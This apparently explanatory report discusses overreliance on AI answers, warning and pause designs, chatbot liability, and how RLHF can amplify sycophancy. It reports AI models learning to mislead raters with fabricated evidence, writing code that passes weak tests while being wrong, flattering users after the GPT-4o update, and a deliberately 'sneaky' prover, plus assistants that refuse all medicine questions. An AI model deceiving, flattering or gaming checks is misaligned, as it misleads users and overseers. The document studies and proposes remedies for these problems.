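| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points, but people also followed right advice less often, so they were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Only the reminder clearly improved this ability. That result is fragile because it was one of many comparisons, and the reminder made no clear difference to this ability on the jars. People had also seen the reminder only a few times, and they may learn to ignore one that appears under every answer. None of the designs significantly changed how many LSAT questions people got right.

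Highlighting can also mislead readers because a model may assign a low probability to a word when several others would do equally well. It might split the probability between "took effect" and "came into force" while assigning a high probability to the treaty's date, and a reader could take the red words as a sign that the date is wrong. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting reduced overreliance in a search task, so it may work better in some settings than in others.

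People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. Bo and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions that people either know or don't, so their results may not apply to someone asking when an event happened.

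### Making the user answer first or wait

Other designs try to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Users may have to answer first, wait a few seconds, or ask to see the AI's answer. Psychologists call these designs cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded that forcing functions can reduce overreliance.

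*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested the effect of letting people answer a question themselves before consulting ChatGPT. The study used 130 people and two well-known puzzles, the bat and the ball and the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant has to decide whether to switch doors. People who worked alone got a third of the answers right, compared with 49% for those who could consult ChatGPT from the start and 67% for those given the chance to answer first. Almost everyone in the last group took that chance, although they could skip it.

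ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always right, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance. People who answered on their own before getting ChatGPT clicked on an average of 1.33 of the ready-made questions to it, compared with 0.63 for the group that had it from the start. They may have done better because they saw more of its right answers. If the answers had been wrong, seeing more of them could have led to worse results. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study AI errors.

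Bo and colleagues' experiment is a harder test, because everyone answered before seeing the advice and half of the advice was bad. People who saw only the advice still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, which helps if they can then work out which is right. Someone who has no idea when a treaty took effect can only guess, and a different answer from the assistant won't help them tell which is right.

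Slowing people down also takes up their time, and ten seconds of it is worth about 4 cents at $15 an hour. If 3% of answers are wrong and the pause leads users to catch one in ten of those errors, the pause is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $14. That could easily be true of answers about combining medicines, but not of every answer about films. The extra effort can also discourage people from using the advice. In the jar task, people who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves were more likely to ignore the advice altogether, even when it was good.

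### Who should carry the burden

Designers disagree about how much of the checking they should leave to users. One view is that an adult who knows an assistant makes mistakes can decide what to do with its answers. The user knows how much harm a mistake would do, which the company usually doesn't. An assistant that declines every question about medicines protects people who would have followed a wrong answer, but it also turns away those who only wanted to know what to ask the pharmacist. A forced pause wastes the time of people who were going to check anyway.

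The opposing view is that users can't act on a warning. Most people in the survey by Google and the Ad Council already thought that AI makes mistakes, so telling them again adds little. They lack a way to tell which answers are wrong. The company can test its assistant on thousands of questions whose answers it knows, so it can find the assistant's weaknesses much more easily than users can.

The two views are easier to reconcile when a warning gives users something to act on. "The chance of error is about 15%, and the court's office can confirm the deadline" enables an adult to make the decision, which a line of small print under every answer does not. Sánchez makes a related argument that, in professional work, the person who signs a report has to answer for its errors, not the model, so the signer needs a trace from each claim to its source more than a statement of the model's confidence.

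In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could wait until after his flight to claim a discount for bereaved travelers. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline liable even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

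Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer easily, since the right answer was on the same site. But he would have needed a reason to doubt what the airline's chatbot told him about the airline's rules. Air Canada wrote those rules and could have compared the chatbot's answers with them before any customer saw an answer.

By contrast, courts have held lawyers responsible for filing fake citations produced by AI tools. They treat these filings as failures of professional checking and don't accept the tool's error as an excuse. In both situations, the responsibility fell on the party that could most easily have found the mistake. Neither settles what should happen when someone with no legal training, who doesn't know the court's rules, gets a wrong deadline from a general assistant whose maker doesn't set those rules.

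## Improving an assistant when users and raters cannot see its errors

Much of what a company knows about its AI tool's performance comes from users. This works well for a phone keyboard, because a typist who rejects a suggestion then types the right word. But a user who believes an assistant's wrong date for a treaty may click the thumbs-up button, and the company then records the wrong answer as a good one.

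*Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook for product designers, uses the term "background errors" for mistakes that neither the system nor the user registers. Its example is a search engine that returns an incorrect result to someone who can't tell it is wrong. Since user feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors, the chapter advises teams to set up a dedicated quality assurance process that looks for problems nobody has thought of.

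The worksheet for Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure* gives less help with this. Teams list background errors alongside other kinds, but the quality assurance exercise mainly covers monitoring errors that users report, for example to customer service or on social media. Among the sources it suggests, interviews and diary studies probably have the best chance of revealing an error that users missed.

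### Why complaints are a poor measure of errors

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. Users notice 200 of the errors and report one in five of those. The company gets 40 complaints, a rate of 0.4%, when the error rate is 5%. In general,

complaint rate = error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

A company could correct for this if it knew the two shares and they never changed. But developers tend to fix the errors they hear about, which changes the share that users notice. In this invented example, a new version makes fewer visible errors and more hidden ones:

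| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors users notice | 200 | 50 |
| Errors users don't notice | 300 | 600 |
| Complaints | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate | 5% | 6.5% |

Complaints have fallen by three-quarters, while errors have risen by 30%.

Users also complain about right answers, perhaps because the answers contradict what they believe. If they complained about 0.4% of the old version's 9,500 right answers, the company would get another 38 complaints, nearly as many as it got about real errors. Developers who acted on every complaint would make some right answers wrong.

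### How ratings become behavior

Companies also use people's judgments to train assistants, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, it has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on a large collection of text and then on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer.
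3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without letting it change too much.

Suppose people ask how long they have to appeal a ruling, and the right answer is 30 days. The model sometimes writes, "Probably 30 days, but it depends on the court, so check with its office." At other times it writes, "You have 60 days, counted from the date on the judge's order." A fifth of the raters know the rule and choose the right answer. The others can't tell which is right, and seven in eight of them choose the answer that sounds sure. The wrong answer wins 0.8 × 7/8 = 70% of the comparisons.

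Under the usual formula, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Here that is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 in favor of the wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what training then does with such a difference. With only two possible answers and ideal training, their result becomes

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

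where β is how strongly training favors high scores. If the model originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, it gives it 37% of the time when β is 1, 58% when β is 2 and 76% when β is 3. Every rater answered honestly, and nobody meant to reward the error.

The result depends on how many raters know the rule. If more than 43% of them did, the right answer would win most comparisons. If 60% did, the wrong answer would win only 35% of comparisons, and training with a β of 2 would reduce its share of the model's answers from 20% to about 7%.

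Shapira and colleagues found both effects in real reward models. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. This made agreement with the user's mistake more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

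### An experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to catch. The models either answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Training changed the raters' judgments a good deal, though it barely changed how often the models were right.

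| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

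The story questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. Raters used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by hand can be fooled in the same way.

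The experiment had serious flaws, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, so the model being trained could seldom find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded good.

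Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but together the two studies support the lesson of the appeal example that training improves accuracy only if whoever gives the reward has some way to tell which answers are right.

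### Flattery in newer assistants

The clearest case in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users, even by endorsing their doubts or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

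Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

Ratings of another assistant show why users are unlikely to flag this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might have distorted users' beliefs or decisions. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of these users said they regretted it. Ratings were lower when users could see that something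 had gone wrong. This is a correlation in a selected sample, because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and the classifiers also make mistakes.

Raters don't always favor agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In one, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, but −2.3 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, so who does the rating and how the task is set up both seem to matter.

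Other stages of training also contribute to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage. After learning to imitate example answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

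Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text were already influenced by a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more so if it came from a professor. But they largely kept their own answers when the user simply objected, while every model with further training gave up right answers more often. Correcting only raters' preferences would therefore leave some of the problem in place.

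Developers can also make an assistant worse with choices that seem kind. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

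### Rewarding what a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, run tests on code, or check a proof in Lean. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. Developers can use the same method for dates and deadlines if they have a reliable list of answers and the scoring doesn't reward guessing.

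A check that covers only part of the task can itself produce hidden errors. In the programming experiment, the reward depended on the two easiest tests for each problem. The trained model learned to write wrong programs that also passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

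No program can decide whether a photographer's suit is deductible or whether someone treated a friend fairly. For those questions, developers still need people's judgment, or a model trained to imitate it.

### Giving raters more to go on

Raters can judge more answers correctly if they have more time and the relevant sources. In the appeal example, a link to the court's rules could let most raters find the deadline. The results from Chandna and colleagues also suggest this, though their "rater" was a reward model. But raters who look up answers judge fewer of them. A rater who needs 20 minutes per answer can judge three an hour, compared with 20 an hour at three minutes each. Sources also don't help when a rater lacks the training to apply them.

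Having someone other than the user rate the answers may also help. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement with their own misconceptions, which an independent rater may not share. They haven't tested this. They also propose subtracting points when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. But developers would have to know which beliefs are false, and the model would still be as sycophantic as it was before the training.

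AI models can assist raters by criticizing an answer or arguing for the opposite one, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which debates between people did not help judges who were short of time, and another in which debates between AI models helped non-experts. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies have tested this kind of help on the subtle, misleading errors that raters need it for.

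Replacing the raters with AI judges can bring the original problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges score answers for values such as supportiveness and empathy, which the researchers chose because these values seemed likely to encourage flattery. A small model trained on the scores showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than when the judges' instructions played those values down.

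### Training answers to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers whose errors are easier to see. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

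The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practiced two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that did.

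The verifier learned to catch subtle errors from the sneaky solutions, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that such a verifier could follow. Although no people took part in the training, human judges became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds, eventually doing as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The method worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or much smaller.

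The prover was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easy to check. The solutions were correct 57.0% of the time before translation and 56.9% after. The translator lost points in training for making a wrong solution convincing, which matters because 43% of the solutions it had to translate were wrong. Kim and Lee used old, small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

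Both methods need problems with known answers for training, and both teams used only school math, where each step of a solution follows from earlier ones. Clearer reasoning can't help a reader check a fact such as a treaty's date, which doesn't follow from anything else in the answer. The training also produces a model that is good at writing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on.

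### Finding errors that nobody reports

None of these methods measures how many hidden errors remain. To estimate that, a company can have experts grade a random sample of all the answers users receive, including those that nobody complained about. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. At ten minutes per answer and $60 an hour, grading them costs $4,000. A sample of this size is too small to give a reliable error rate for rare topics. If 1% of questions concern medicines, it will contain about four of them, so the company needs a separate sample for that subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 4% to 6% between two versions of the assistant, experts would have to grade about 1,900 answers from each.

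Experts miss errors too, and the company can measure how many by adding answers it knows to be right or wrong to their work. If they flag a share c of the planted wrong answers and a share f of the planted right ones, then

error rate = (share of real answers flagged − f) / (c − f)

Suppose experts flag 3% of real answers, 40% of the planted errors and 1% of the planted right answers. The error rate is then (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or about 5.1%, not 3%. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

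A company could test the assistant itself with planted questions. For example, it could collect the filing deadlines of 200 courts from the courts' own websites, then ask about them through the same system that users have and repeat the questions after each update. It could also ask each question again with a wrong deadline suggested by the user, as Yao and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions, and count how often the answer changes. Developers have to keep the questions out of the training data and update the answers when the rules change. Even then, the assistant may do better on planted questions than on real users' questions, which often leave out details.

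AI classifiers can review far more conversations than experts can. Sharma and colleagues used them to examine 1.5 million conversations without reading users' messages themselves, and found signs of severe distortion of users' beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. But they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer might never do so.

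To learn about such cases, a company can ask users for permission to contact them later. Suppose it emails 1,000 people who asked about appeal deadlines, and 200 reply, of whom 10 say the court rejected their appeal as late. The rate among those who replied is 5%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be from 1% to 81%, depending on what happened to the other 800. Phoning 100 people repeatedly until 95 have answered would be more informative. If five of the 95 had missed the deadline, the rate among all 100 would be between 5% and 10%. The company would still have to find out whether its assistant's answer caused the missed deadlines, and it can use this method only for questions where later events show whether the answer was right.

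An audit protects users only if the company is willing to act on it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI weighed its expert testers' doubts against users' approval and chose to rely on the users. It has since committed to holding back a model over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when tests with users look good.
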